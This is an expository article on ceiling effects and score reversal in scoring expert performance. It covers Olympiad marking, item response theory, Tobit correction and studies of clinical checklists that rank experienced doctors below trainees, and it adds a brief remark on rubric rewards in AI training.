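# Ceiling effects and top-band scoring in the assessment of expert performance

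## What a ceiling effect is and how expert performance is scored

Examiners usually score complex work, such as an essay, a mathematical proof or a medical consultation, with a rubric. A rubric is a set of criteria, with rules for turning work into a mark, that someone wrote before seeing the work. Nearly every rubric has a maximum score. When candidates do better than its writers expected, the maximum can hide how much better they did. Specialists in educational measurement call this a ceiling effect.

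A clear case comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants attempt six problems over two days. IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) allow at most seven points for each, under marking schemes that a jury of team leaders approves beforehand. At the 2005 Olympiad in Mérida, Mexico, the hardest problem was the third. Contestants had to show that, for any positive numbers x, y and z whose product is at least 1,

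(x⁵ − x²)/(x⁵ + y² + z²) + (y⁵ − y²)/(y⁵ + z² + x²) + (z⁵ − z²)/(z⁵ + x² + y²) ≥ 0.

Gronau (2005), in *46. Internationale Mathematik-Olympiade (IMO)*, urged readers to try the problem themselves first, and expected that a solution might take them many pages. Iurie Boreico, a student from Moldova, solved it in a few lines. The sum is awkward because its three fractions have different denominators. Boreico replaced the first denominator with x³(x² + y² + z²), showed that this never makes the fraction larger, and did the same for the other two. After cancelling, all three fractions have the denominator x² + y² + z², and their numerators add up to x² + y² + z² − 1/x − 1/y − 1/z. Since xyz is at least 1, 1/x is at most yz, and likewise for the other two. So the numerator is at least x² + y² + z² − xy − yz − zx, which is half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)² and therefore never negative.

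Boreico got seven points, the maximum. Two members of the British team also got seven for their own proofs, according to the problem-by-problem marks their team leader recorded in *The 46th International Mathematical Olympiad in Mexico* (Smith, 2005). The jury could not give Boreico a higher mark, so it awarded a special prize for elegance, the first in ten years. A year later Boreico again scored 42 out of 42, but received no special prize. Smith (2006), in *IMO 2006 in Slovenia*, joked that the performance was "clearly on a downward slide", although the two scores were identical.

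A ceiling effect is the loss of distinction among the best performances because many of them reach or approach the maximum score. The 2005 totals show a small one. Sixteen of the 513 contestants scored the full 42 points, compared with four the year before. Yet the contestants together earned only 33.0% of the available points, and Gronau judged the year hard overall but a little easier for the very best. Average difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether a test can distinguish among the best performances.

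A test can have a ceiling effect even if no one reaches the maximum score. Coe (2025), who studies school assessments in England, looked at a commercial reading test that 1,254 pupils took at the start of Year 6, aged about ten. Only six got full marks, but the scores clustered towards the upper end. To reproduce this distribution in a simulation, Coe had to aim all 50 questions at the lower half of the ability range. A simulated pupil in the top quarter then had at least a 78% chance of getting any question right. Such pupils rarely score 50, but the test has no questions hard enough to separate them properly.

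### Five ways to turn a performance into a score

Unlike school tests of this kind, expert performance mostly has no right answers, so how an examiner arrives at the score matters much more. In an invented example, the candidate is a doctor who has a ten-minute consultation with an actor playing a man with three days of chest pain. The doctor has to find out what is wrong and agree with the patient what to do next while an examiner watches.

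With an analytic rubric, the examiner judges each criterion on a fixed list separately and combines the judgements by a rule. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes a common version in which the examiner rates each criterion, multiplies the rating by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the criteria are questioning, physical examination, reasoning and communication, each rated from 0 to 5, with weights of 3, 2, 3 and 2. A candidate with ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 5 gets 15 + 8 + 12 + 10 = 45 points out of 50. Reasoning can contribute at most 15 points, even if the candidate's reasoning is the best the examiner has ever heard. Other analytic rubrics are grids, with a row for each criterion and a written description in each cell. The examiner picks the best-fitting cell in each row, and the cells usually have numbers that count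 towards a total.

A checklist is an analytic rubric whose items are mostly marked done or not done. For the chest pain example, it might have twenty items, such as asking when the pain began, asking whether it spreads to the arm, and measuring the blood pressure. The score is the number of ticks. Much of the appeal of a checklist is that it needs less judgement from the examiner. But a tick doesn't show how well the candidate did something or whether there was a good reason to do it. A shrewd question that settles the diagnosis gets one tick, like any other question on the list, or none if it isn't listed.

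A levels-based mark scheme has a short paragraph describing each band of marks. The examiner chooses the band that fits the performance best, then a mark within it. Sadler calls this a holistic rubric. The descriptions are indicative and need not mention the same criteria at every level. For the consultation, the top band might run from 16 to 20 marks and read: "Takes a focused history, identifies the likely cause and agrees a safe plan with the patient." A good newly qualified doctor could fit that description and get 16, and the best cardiologist in the country could get at most four marks more.

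A global rating is an examiner's overall rating of the performance on a short scale, such as 1 (clear fail) to 5 (excellent). The examiner at the chest-pain station writes down one digit. Some clinical examiners also use the term when they rate several broad traits separately.

Holistic judgement is the broadest of these terms, because it names a way of judging and leaves open how the examiner records the result. The examiner makes one judgement of the quality of the whole performance, without adding up separate criteria. In Sadler's account, examiners notice whatever stands out, form an overall impression, and place it on the grading scale. They use criteria only afterwards, to explain the grade. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States defines holistic scoring more narrowly, as an overall judgement that uses "specified criteria".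 The difference matters for exceptional work, because an examiner who judges as Sadler describes can give credit for a quality that no written criterion covers.

Holistic judgement does not by itself remove the ceiling. An examiner who scores a consultation holistically from 1 to 5 still cannot give more than 5. Asking the examiner only which of two consultations was better avoids this limit, because there is no top mark.

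### Three ways to miss the better performance

Suppose consultation A is better than consultation B. The scores can fail to reflect this in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The scale may run out, so that A and B both score at or near the maximum and their scores no longer show the difference between them. Harder tasks or a higher top mark would reveal it again, provided that the extra marks reward whatever makes A better. Marking Boreico's problem out of ten instead of seven, with no mention of elegance, would still have left him tied with every other complete solution. One could fairly object that the IMO's scheme worked as intended, since it measures whether a proof is complete and correct, and nobody had promised to reward elegance, which is a separate quality. NCME uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for a test that leaves out an important part of what it is meant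 to measure. Whether elegance is part of what the Olympiad should measure is debatable, though the jury evidently thought it deserved something.

Score reversal, in which a scoring rule gives the more expert performance the lower score, is worse than a tie. It happens even when the examiner applies the rule correctly. For example, an experienced cardiologist might recognise the cause after three answers and skip eight of the twenty checklist items as irrelevant, scoring 12. A trainee with no idea what is wrong might ask about everything and score 20. Raising the checklist's maximum score would not fix this, and adding similar items could widen the gap. Medical educators have studied whether real checklists behave this way.

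A judge may also fail to recognise the better performance, even when the scale has room for it and the criteria are sensible. This nearly happened twice at the 2005 Olympiad with the British team alone. Coordinators, the problem specialists who agree the marks with each country's leaders, thought they had found a hole in Nathan Kettle's proof for the third problem, but after careful analysis they found none and gave it full marks. Andre Kueh's solution to the sixth problem looked rather like a flawed one they had already seen. According to Smith, the British deputy leader spent half an hour taking them through it line by line before they accepted that it was worth seven out of seven.

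Both students had expert advocates, and people can check a proof step by step. A candidate in a consultation usually has neither advantage. An examiner who knows less cardiology than the candidate may mistake an expert shortcut for an oversight and mark it down. From the score alone, this looks the same as a score reversal. Telling the two apart takes a more expert judge, who can watch the same consultation and say whether the fault lay in the scoring rule or in the examiner.

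The usual statistics are little help with these problems. Reliability is how consistent scores stay when the measurement is repeated, for instance by a second examiner. Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. If two examiners both count 12 ticks for the cardiologist and 20 for the trainee, their scores are reliable, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the trainee is the better doctor. Ceilings can be just as hard to notice. Coe found that mild ones, like that of the reading test, make only a small difference to a test's reliability or its correlations with other measures. A severe ceiling might well affect those figures more, but a high reliability coefficient is no evidence that the top of the scale is working.

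### What the examination is for

Darr points out in *Hitting the roof* that a ceiling effect is not always a problem, and that one has to ask what the results are for. In *Assessment in schools*, James cites the researcher Paul Newton's count of 22 purposes of assessment and warns that results fit for one purpose may be unfit for another. For ceiling effects, the main distinction is whether the examination is meant to certify a minimum standard, select among candidates or guide learning.

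Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe the overarching goal of professional licensing as ensuring that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence, in order to protect the public. Specialist certification likewise certifies a minimum, though often at a more advanced level of practice. The result depends on the cut score, the score that separates a pass from a fail. If the cut score is 60 out of 100, having a third of the candidates bunched above 95 affects no one's licence, and the examiners have good reason to concentrate their questions near 60, where the doubtful cases are. But score reversal, or an examiner who mistakes skill for carelessness, can push a capable practitioner below the cut score.

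How much a ceiling effect harms selection depends on how far up the scale the selectors have to choose. The sixteen-way tie at the 2005 Olympiad did not affect who won gold, since everyone with 35 points or more did. But a university choosing three of those sixteen students for scholarships could not have used their totals to decide. Near-ties are hardly more useful. When most of a strong field scores within a point or two of the maximum, the ranking probably depends more on who made a careless slip than on who is the better mathematician.

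A ceiling is easiest to overlook when a test is used to guide learning, because a high mark looks like good news. People increasingly expect examinations that serve other purposes to guide learning too, an expectation that Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, trace back at least to the standards movement in American schools in the 1980s. A student with full marks learns nothing from them about what to work on next. A ceiling also makes progress hard to see. Coe gives the example of a pupil who scores 45 out of 50 in autumn and 48 at the end of the year, which could reflect a small improvement or a large one that the test couldn't register. Coe also compared the highest- and lowest-attaining Year 6 classes in one analysis. If both had made the same real gains, the raw scores of the top classes would have shown only 64% as much progress as those of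 the bottom classes. Anyone judging teachers by those scores would wrongly conclude that the teachers of the strongest pupils were less effective.

Developers now use rubrics to train AI systems. They score a system's answers against criteria that people have written for a good answer, and use this score, known as a rubric reward, to adjust the system towards higher-scoring answers. If the system can already produce better answers than the people who wrote the rubric, the training process cannot distinguish a very good answer from a better one when both get the top score, and a score reversal trains the system to prefer the worse answer.

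## Checking whether a scale has run out at the top

The quickest way to look for a ceiling effect is to count the candidates with full marks. In *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), Terwee and colleagues classed a health questionnaire as having a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. They based their criteria on existing guidelines and consensus within their research group, so the 15% is a convention rather than a measured point at which harm begins. In *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (2008), Wang, Zhang and colleagues advised researchers who track people over time to be cautious when more than 20% reach the maximum on any occasion, though 18% was enough to distort some results in their simulations.

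A test can stay under these limits and still have a ceiling, as Coe's reading test did when only about 0.5% of the pupils got full marks. The share also depends on which pupils are counted. In *Combatting Ceiling Effects*, Hujar (2022) took several hundred thousand American pupils' scores from a test that reaches well above their grade and cut them off where a state test would have stopped. Fewer than 1% of all the scores hit this artificial ceiling, but among pupils at or above the 95th percentile, 7% to 14% did. Examiners who care about the top of the scale should therefore count full marks within a strong group, preferably one chosen by other evidence, such as an earlier examination. Small cohorts also need some caution, because in a specialist examination with twenty candidates, three full marks already make 15%.

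The next check is whether scores bunch just below the maximum. Wang and colleagues analysed a memory test in which 608 adults heard the same twelve words four times and recalled as many as they could after each hearing. Among those under 40, the share who recalled all twelve rose from 1% on the first trial to 44% on the last, and the standard deviation of their scores shrank from 1.81 words to 1.36. Among those aged 60 and over, only 16% recalled all twelve on the last trial, and the spread of their scores grew slightly. A spread that narrows as the average nears the maximum is a warning sign of a ceiling effect, but people may also have become more alike because they have all reached the most they can do, which psychologists call an asymptote. A harder task is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

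The next check is the pass rate of each item. An item that everyone passes adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the ranking. Pass rates for the whole cohort can be misleading, though. North Carolina asked the question writers for its state tests to make a quarter of the items hard, meaning that 20% to 30% of pupils could answer them. But as Hujar points out, every item stayed within the syllabus for the pupils' own grade, so a question that most of the class gets wrong may be routine for a pupil who is a year ahead. Hujar cites a comparison across three other states in which 14% to 37% of pupils were at least a year ahead in mathematics.

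In a rubric, each criterion is the equivalent of a test item. If every candidate near the distinction mark gets 5 out of 5 for communication, that criterion does not help to rank them. Pass rates give information only about the criteria already in the rubric, and Sadler has a separate test for whether a rubric covers everything that makes work good.

The remaining check is whether measurement error grows towards the top. The standard error of a score is roughly how much it would vary if the candidate took many equivalent tests. Testing organisations often quote a single average figure, but the error usually varies along the scale. Hujar notes that on scaled scores it is largest at the two extremes. *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* describes how Smarter Balanced, which produces tests for schools in several American states, calculates the error separately at each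 level of ability. This requires a model of how candidates of different ability perform on each question.

### Item response theory and the perfect paper

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a candidate's total as a true score plus some error. The meaning of a total of 18 out of 20 then depends on how hard the paper was. Item response theory works with the individual items instead. It places candidates and items on the same scale and gives the probability that a given candidate will pass a given item.

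The simplest version is the Rasch model, which has one number for the candidate's ability, θ, and one for the item's difficulty, b:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. If a candidate's ability equals an item's difficulty, P, the chance of passing, is 0.5. It rises to 73% for a candidate one logit above the item's difficulty, 88% at two logits and 95% at three, so each further logit makes less difference. More elaborate models add a number for how sharply an item separates strong candidates from weak ones, and another for how often people guess the answer.

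The maximum-likelihood estimate of a candidate's ability is the value of θ that makes their answers most probable. If a test has ten items, all with difficulty 0, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the probability of a particular set of answers with r correct is P^r × (1 − P)^(10 − r). This is largest when P equals r/10, so a candidate with five correct answers gets an estimate of 0 logits, and one with nine gets ln 9, or about 2.2.

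With ten correct answers, the expression becomes P^10, which rises with ability towards 1 but never reaches it. It is 0.35 at an ability of 2.2 logits, 0.74 at 3.5, 0.94 at 5 and 0.99 at 7. No finite ability therefore fits a perfect paper best. Mixing easy and hard items doesn't help, because the probability of passing each one still rises with ability.

Testing organisations do report a score for a perfect paper, but to calculate it they need a further assumption, for instance about how ability varies among pupils in general. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) uses the Rasch model for its school tests. According to ACER's *Why was my student's scale score higher than the most difficult item*, pupils who answer everything correctly are likely to get a score above the difficulty of the hardest item they saw, with a wide margin of error. That score may be too high, so a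 lower one on a retest doesn't necessarily mean the pupil has gone backwards.

Easy items also tell examiners little about strong candidates who do make the odd mistake. In the Rasch model, the information an item provides about a candidate is P(1 − P), which is greatest when the candidate has an even chance of passing. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose candidate A passes each of the ten items with probability 0.90, and candidate B with probability 0.97. Their abilities are 2.20 and 3.48 logits, a gap of 1.28. For A, the total information is 10 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.90, which makes the standard error about 1.05 logits. For B it is 10 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.291, and the standard error is about 1.85. B is the better candidate, and the test measures B much less precisely. (The approximation is rough for so short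 a test, particularly for B, who usually makes no mistakes at all.)

A gets full marks 35% of the time (0.90^10) and B 74% of the time (0.97^10). If each takes the test once, B scores higher only 54% of the time. They tie 35% of the time, and A scores higher the remaining 11%.

This is easy to miss from the marks alone. In marks out of ten, B's results vary less between sittings than A's, with a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.95, because B's marks have so little room to move. A table of errors in raw marks can therefore mislead, and the error check needs to use the ability scale, because raw marks look most reliable where they are least informative about ability.

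If the examiner replaces the ten items with harder ones, at a difficulty of 2.84 logits, halfway between the two candidates, A passes each about 35% of the time and B about 65%. The standard error drops to about 0.67 logits for both, and B outscores A 89% of the time. The examiner would need 78 of the original items to measure B this precisely. Adding items of the same difficulty is therefore a poor way to raise a test's ceiling, as is adding rubric criteria that a strong candidate, or an AI system in training, already meets almost every time.

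### Borrowing a harder test

Schools already have harder items in the tests they give to older pupils. Giving these tests to able younger children is called above-level testing. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation (2018), an American scholarship charity, compares grade-level testing to measuring every child with a four-foot stick. It shows three pupils with similar, near-perfect scores on a grade-level test but very different scores on an above-level test.

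Hansen (1992), in *Discovering highly gifted students*, credits the psychologist Leta Hollingworth with introducing the practice in 1916, when she tested a pupil known as "Child E" with the original Stanford-Binet, Lewis Terman's adaptation of the French Binet-Simon intelligence scale. American universities later built talent searches on the same idea. In the best-known form, seventh-graders, who are about twelve, take a college admissions test such as the ACT, which was designed for pupils four or five years older. Many get low scores, but the scores spread out again.

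Not every centre still offers this. The University of Iowa's Belin-Blank Center currently refers families elsewhere, according to its *Academic Talent Search*. Northwestern University's Center for Talent Development does offer it, and its *Above-Grade-Level Assessment* argues that both grade-level and computer-adaptive tests can provide only limited information about advanced learners. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the previous answers. The objection is fair if the test stops at the pupil's own grade, because it will then run out of hard questions just as a grade-level test does. It is weaker against MAP Growth, the adaptive test in Hujar's study, which can move on to material from higher grades.

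A harder test extends the scale only if its questions measure the same thing in younger children as in older ones. A problem that tests reasoning at seventeen may only test whether a twelve-year-old has seen the notation. Warne and colleagues examined this in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups* (2016), comparing gifted middle-school pupils with the older examinees the tests were meant for. In the first of two studies, largely the same items were hard for both groups.

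The way the harder test is scored can also matter. In *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners*, LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues (2020) compared classical scoring with item response theory for 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades 4 to 6 who took above-level tests in mathematics, reading and science. Classical scoring gives two pupils with the same number of correct answers the same raw score. Item response theory can take account of which questions they got right, and LeBeau and colleagues argue that these finer distinctions may affect which pupils a school considers ready for advanced coursework. The Rasch model can't make these distinctions among pupils who took the same items, because it gives everyone with the same total the same estimate. Making them requires a model that allows some items to separate candidates more sharply than others. No model can separate two perfect papers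 this way, since their patterns of answers are identical.

Checking for a ceiling is worth the effort because the evidence suggests that differences among the very best scorers are not mostly noise and are related to achievement outside the test. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation reports that even within the top 1%, children with higher scores accomplish more as adults. The foundation advocates for high-scoring pupils, and the association doesn't show that ability alone produced the later success, since high scorers may also have had better teaching and more opportunities. But researchers could not have found this pattern using a test on which the whole top 1% tied.

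The idea is harder to apply to working professionals. A school can borrow a test written for seventeen-year-olds, but often no more advanced exam exists for an experienced cardiologist. The examiners then have to invent harder cases themselves, and they may not know what would challenge a candidate who is better than they are.

### Correcting growth estimates for a ceiling

A ceiling especially distorts measures of growth, because people who improve tend to reach it just when their improvement should show. Wang and colleagues measured this distortion by simulation. They simulated 200 people taking a test five times, and repeated this 500 times. On average, people started at 7.5 points and gained 5 points in equal steps, and their gains were unrelated to their starting scores. The researchers then capped scores at 15, 14 or 13 points and fitted an ordinary growth model that treated the capped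 scores as real.

| Maximum score | Share at the maximum on the last test | Estimated gain (true value 5.0) | Estimated correlation between starting level and gain (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.01 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | −0.24 |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | −0.41 |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | −0.60 |

The underestimated gain is probably less serious than the ceiling's other two effects. The correlation in the last column would lead a researcher to conclude that people who start out strong learn more slowly, although the data were constructed so that they don't. The ceiling also made steady progress look as if it were levelling off. A standard statistical test correctly selected a straight line over a curve in 95% of the runs without a ceiling, but in none of the runs with the maximum at 13.

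In *Value-Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts examined the effect of test ceilings on estimates of how much individual teachers contribute to their pupils' progress. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of ceilings, but they changed significantly once conditions came close to those of minimum-competency tests, which most pupils find easy.

Researchers often ignore ceiling effects when they analyse scores. *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects* (Liu and Wang, 2020) reviewed 96 articles that mentioned ceiling or floor effects. Of the 50 that compared groups by analysis of variance, 35 treated scores at the ceiling or floor as true values. If ability follows a normal distribution and 20% of people are at the ceiling, this approach puts the average 0.11 standard deviations too low and shrinks the variance to 69% of its true size. Some researchers excluded the people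 at the ceiling, which is worse because it removes the best performers and puts the average 0.35 standard deviations too low.

Tobit regression is a better remedy. It treats a maximum score as censored, meaning that the true value is at least that high. Let c be the maximum, m the score the model predicts for a candidate, and σ the typical size of the model's errors. The method chooses the model's coefficients and σ to make the observed scores most probable. A candidate who scored y, below the maximum, contributes f((y − m)/σ)/σ to the likelihood, where f is the standard normal density. A candidate at the maximum contributes 1 − F((c − m)/σ), the probability of a true score of c or more, where F is the cumulative normal distribution. In effect, the method estimates the hidden part of the distribution from the shape of the visible part. If 20% of candidates score the maximum, a normal curve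 implies that the maximum is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and that those candidates' true scores average 1.40 standard deviations above it.

In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the Tobit model brought the estimated gain back to 5.00 under all three ceilings. On the memory test, the ordinary model estimated that the under-40s improved least over the four trials, by 3.57 words compared with 3.81 for the over-60s, whereas the Tobit model estimated that they improved most, by 4.30 words compared with 3.96.

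Hujar's results with school tests were much weaker. Hujar had the real scores that the artificial ceiling hid, and so could check how much of the lost growth the method restored. Among pupils at or above the 95th percentile, it restored between 21% and 62.5%, depending on the subject and age group. Among those at or above the 98th, it restored only about 12% in the worst case. Wang and colleagues' almost perfect recovery is not surprising, because they generated their data from the same model they then fitted. Hujar's ceiling varied with the pupils' grade, but the software allowed only one ceiling, and the scores of a group chosen for its high scores may not follow a normal curve closely enough.

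The assumption of equal spread can also fail. Liu and Wang simulated two groups of 200 with the same true average, one of which varied 1.5 times as much as the other. With 20% of the less varied group at the ceiling, the test's false-positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 33% when they ignored the ceiling, 93% when they discarded the top scorers and 11% when they used censored regression. They got better results by correcting each group's average and variance separately, using the share of that group at the ceiling, but this method still assumes a normal distribution.

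Even when all its assumptions hold, Tobit regression only corrects estimates for groups. It predicts the same true score for two candidates with full marks and the same background. If one of them comes from a stronger school, the model may predict a higher score for that candidate, but only because other pupils from that school did well. A scholarship committee could hardly defend choosing on that basis. To choose among the sixteen students who tied on 42 points at the 2005 Olympiad, the committee would have to read their proofs again or set them another problem.

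## Clinical checklists that give experts lower scores than trainees

Harder questions help when strong candidates all reach the top of a scale, but they don't help with score reversal, where the more expert performance gets the lower score. The best-known evidence of reversal comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical candidates rotate through timed stations and examiners score them at each one. At many stations the candidate interviews a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case to every candidate.

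*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents training in family practice and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with standardised patients with psychiatric problems. An examiner scored every interview with both a checklist and a global rating. The physicians got significantly higher global ratings than the residents and clerks, but significantly lower checklist scores.

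This is a reversal only if the global rating is the better measure of expertise. Hodges and colleagues also asked everyone for a diagnosis, once after two minutes and again at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. With so few people and only two cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no direct evidence that the physicians were better at diagnosis. It does show that two common ways of scoring the same interview can rank groups in opposite orders.

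### Why experts might collect fewer points

The usual explanation is that beginners gather a lot of information and then look for a pattern, while experienced doctors form a few hypotheses early and ask only what could change their minds. Suppose a doctor is already 95% sure of the diagnosis. The next checklist item is a symptom found in 60% of patients with the disease and 50% of similar patients without it. The doctor should become 95.8% sure if the patient has the symptom and 93.8% sure if not. Neither answer would change the treatment, so the doctor skips the question and loses the point.

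*Beyond Clinical Experience* (Nendaz, Gut and colleagues, 2006) tested part of this explanation. Six experienced internists (specialists in general adult medicine), six residents and six senior medical students worked through the same seven complaints, such as cough, headache and weight loss, with a standardised patient and no time limit. Afterwards they listened to a recording and explained why they had asked each question.

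| Average per case | Internists | Residents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 15.2 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Different findings collected | 61 | 77 | 73 |
| Findings collected before the final diagnosis first came up | 9.8 | 24 | 23 |
| Share of correct diagnoses | 81% | 45% | 36% |

A checklist with one point per finding would have put the internists last, although they got the diagnosis right about twice as often. The difference in the number of findings was not statistically significant, as might be expected with six people per group. Nendaz and colleagues also report that the internists' findings were more relevant, but this is weak evidence because they measured relevance by how many of the experts with the correct diagnosis had collected the same finding, which favored the experts. The accuracy result doesn't have this problem, because the correct diagnoses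 came from the charts of real patients.

After allowing for experience, the odds of a correct diagnosis in the study were about 24 times higher when the doctor thought of it within the first ten questions (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 222, so the direction is much clearer than the size). Thoroughness also helped, as each additional hypothesis that a doctor explored raised the odds by about 8%. Nendaz and colleagues thought that exploring more hypotheses particularly helped the younger participants. A checklist that gives points for breadth might therefore be reasonable for scoring students but bad for scoring cardiologists.

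The internists and residents both collected about four findings a minute, so the internists collected fewer mainly because they stopped sooner. At a station that lasts exactly 15 minutes, the two groups might have collected the same number. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to fully explain the 1999 result, and a follow-up suggests another possible reason. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, videotaped interviews in the same format, with three groups of the same kind and size, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. Much of the rest was empathy, information and summaries, which receive no marks on a checklist that only counts questions.

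Checklists could include items for these behaviours, and Hodges and colleagues recommended giving credit for them. But only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting and classifying utterances.

Medical educators had already seen problems with scoring thoroughness in written tests. In a patient management problem, a written format popular in the 1960s and 1970s, the candidate reads a short description of a patient and chooses from long lists of questions, examinations and tests, uncovering the result of each one. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, Sprafka (1973) gave three modified problems to 30 students about to start their fourth year of medical school, and scored thoroughness, efficiency and accuracy separately. A single total would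 let a candidate make up for a wrong diagnosis by asking a lot of questions. In another dissertation at Michigan State University, Gordon found that a more thorough history and examination went with higher diagnostic costs but not with more accurate diagnosis. Both studied students, so their results are evidence about the value of thoroughness but not about how experts score. Educators eventually lost confidence in the format, partly because experienced doctors often did no better on it than trainees.

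Rubrics of this kind are still in use. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of whether AI helps doctors choose what to do next for a patient, used one that gives more comprehensive answers higher scores.

Exam technique may also explain some of the gap. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions. They did better on the checklist and worse on broader ratings, and students who expected the broader ratings did the opposite. Clerks and residents take exams regularly and know what earns points, whereas a family physician who left training years ago may conduct the interview as if the patient were real.

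### Evidence from other specialties

Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, objected that the case against checklists rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. The other 13 fit neither pattern, and presumably include some where neither measure tracked training.

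Wood and Pugh's data are good evidence that checklists can measure progress during training. But every candidate was a trainee, whereas the low scores in 1999 belonged to physicians who had finished training. The data therefore cannot show whether scores that rise through four years of residency fall once doctors practise on their own.

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, cite a 2015 systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues of 45 studies that used both a checklist and a global rating in simulations, mostly of surgery, endoscopy and emergencies. Ilgen and colleagues found better evidence for checklists than earlier work had suggested. The average correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.76. Examiners agreed about as well on checklists (0.81) as on global ratings (0.78), but global ratings were more consistent across stations (0.80 against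 0.69).

Checklist scores can correlate strongly with global ratings across a whole group even when the few most experienced people score lower than less experienced ones. Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, asked 23 people, from medical students to senior neonatologists, to put a breathing tube into a newborn mannequin. Four neonatologists from other hospitals scored videos of the attempts. Across the whole group, checklist scores correlated with global ratings at 0.85. But people with 30 to 100 successful intubations averaged 13.8 out of 18 on the checklist, while those with more than 100 averaged 10.5, about the same as people with 1 to 29. The most experienced doctors still did well on the global rating.

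Johnston and colleagues suggest that these doctors either skipped preparatory steps because they were confident or no longer did the procedure often enough. They consider the skipping risky, because a doctor who has not prepared may be in trouble if the intubation turns out to be difficult. Checklist scores also correlated at 0.95 with one measure of how good the person's view of the baby's airway was, so the items were evidently connected to something that matters, at least across the full range from beginner to expert.

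The same ambiguity appears in *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians*. Hock, Shah and colleagues (2021) had 17 attending physicians (the American term for fully qualified specialists) from an emergency department insert a catheter into a large vein on a model of the neck. On average the physicians completed 78% of the 29 checklist items, and only one met the passing standard of no more than three missed. Yet their global ratings averaged 4.8 out of 5. Those with more than ten years in practice scored about 13 percentage points lower on the checklist than those with five or fewer.

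Hock and colleagues suspected that skills had decayed. Half the physicians had inserted no more than two or three of these catheters in the past year, and ultrasound guidance was a relatively new skill in their specialty. The high global ratings are not strong evidence against this, because the raters may have known the colleagues they were rating. The ratings also had a ceiling effect, with an average of 4.8 out of 5, so they could hardly have shown that the veterans were better even if they were. In *Attending physician adherence to a 29 component central venous catheter bundle checklist*, a larger group of 108 experienced physicians scored similarly, with a median of 76% for the neck procedure, but this was still higher than residents' scores before simulation training.

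In medicine generally, performance may decline with experience. The Harvard Gazette (2005) reported on a review of 62 studies, led by Niteesh Choudhry, which found that doctors with more years in practice may be less likely to provide technically appropriate care. Years in practice are therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of expertise, and lower checklist scores for more senior doctors may sometimes be correct.

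Experts don't always score lower than trainees on checklists. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had 15 newly trained interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants make ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who didn't know who had made which images graded several features of each image from 1 to 5, with 0 for anything missing. The median scores, out of 440, were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. The consultants were also the fastest, with a median of 17 minutes compared with 35 for the interns.

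Two features of this checklist probably kept the consultants from scoring lower than the residents. The expert graded the finished images, so consultants lost no marks for getting a good image quickly, and the grades measured quality, so doing something well scored higher than merely doing it. The checklist separated the two groups more clearly than the global rating, which had a median of 4 out of 5 for both.

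*Evaluating pre-anesthesia assessment performance in residency* reports the scores of 109 residents and 16 senior anaesthetists who assessed a standardised patient before an operation. Scores on the marking grid rose in the early years of residency and then levelled off. The senior anaesthetists scored no higher or lower than residents in their fourth and fifth years.

The case for reversal depends heavily on global ratings, so it matters what they measure. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa dissertation, analysed two stations, on depression and delirium, from a medical licensing OSCE with 1,587 candidates. At each station, one physician filled in a checklist and another used a rating scale. The rating scales had higher internal consistency, meaning that their items agreed more with one another (0.87 and 0.79,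 against 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists). But the rating-scale scores were most closely related to a separate rating of how the candidate interacted with the patient. An examiner who likes a candidate's manner may also rate everything else more highly, which would make the scores more consistent but no better at measuring clinical skill. Such a bias would favour experienced physicians, who have talked to thousands of patients.

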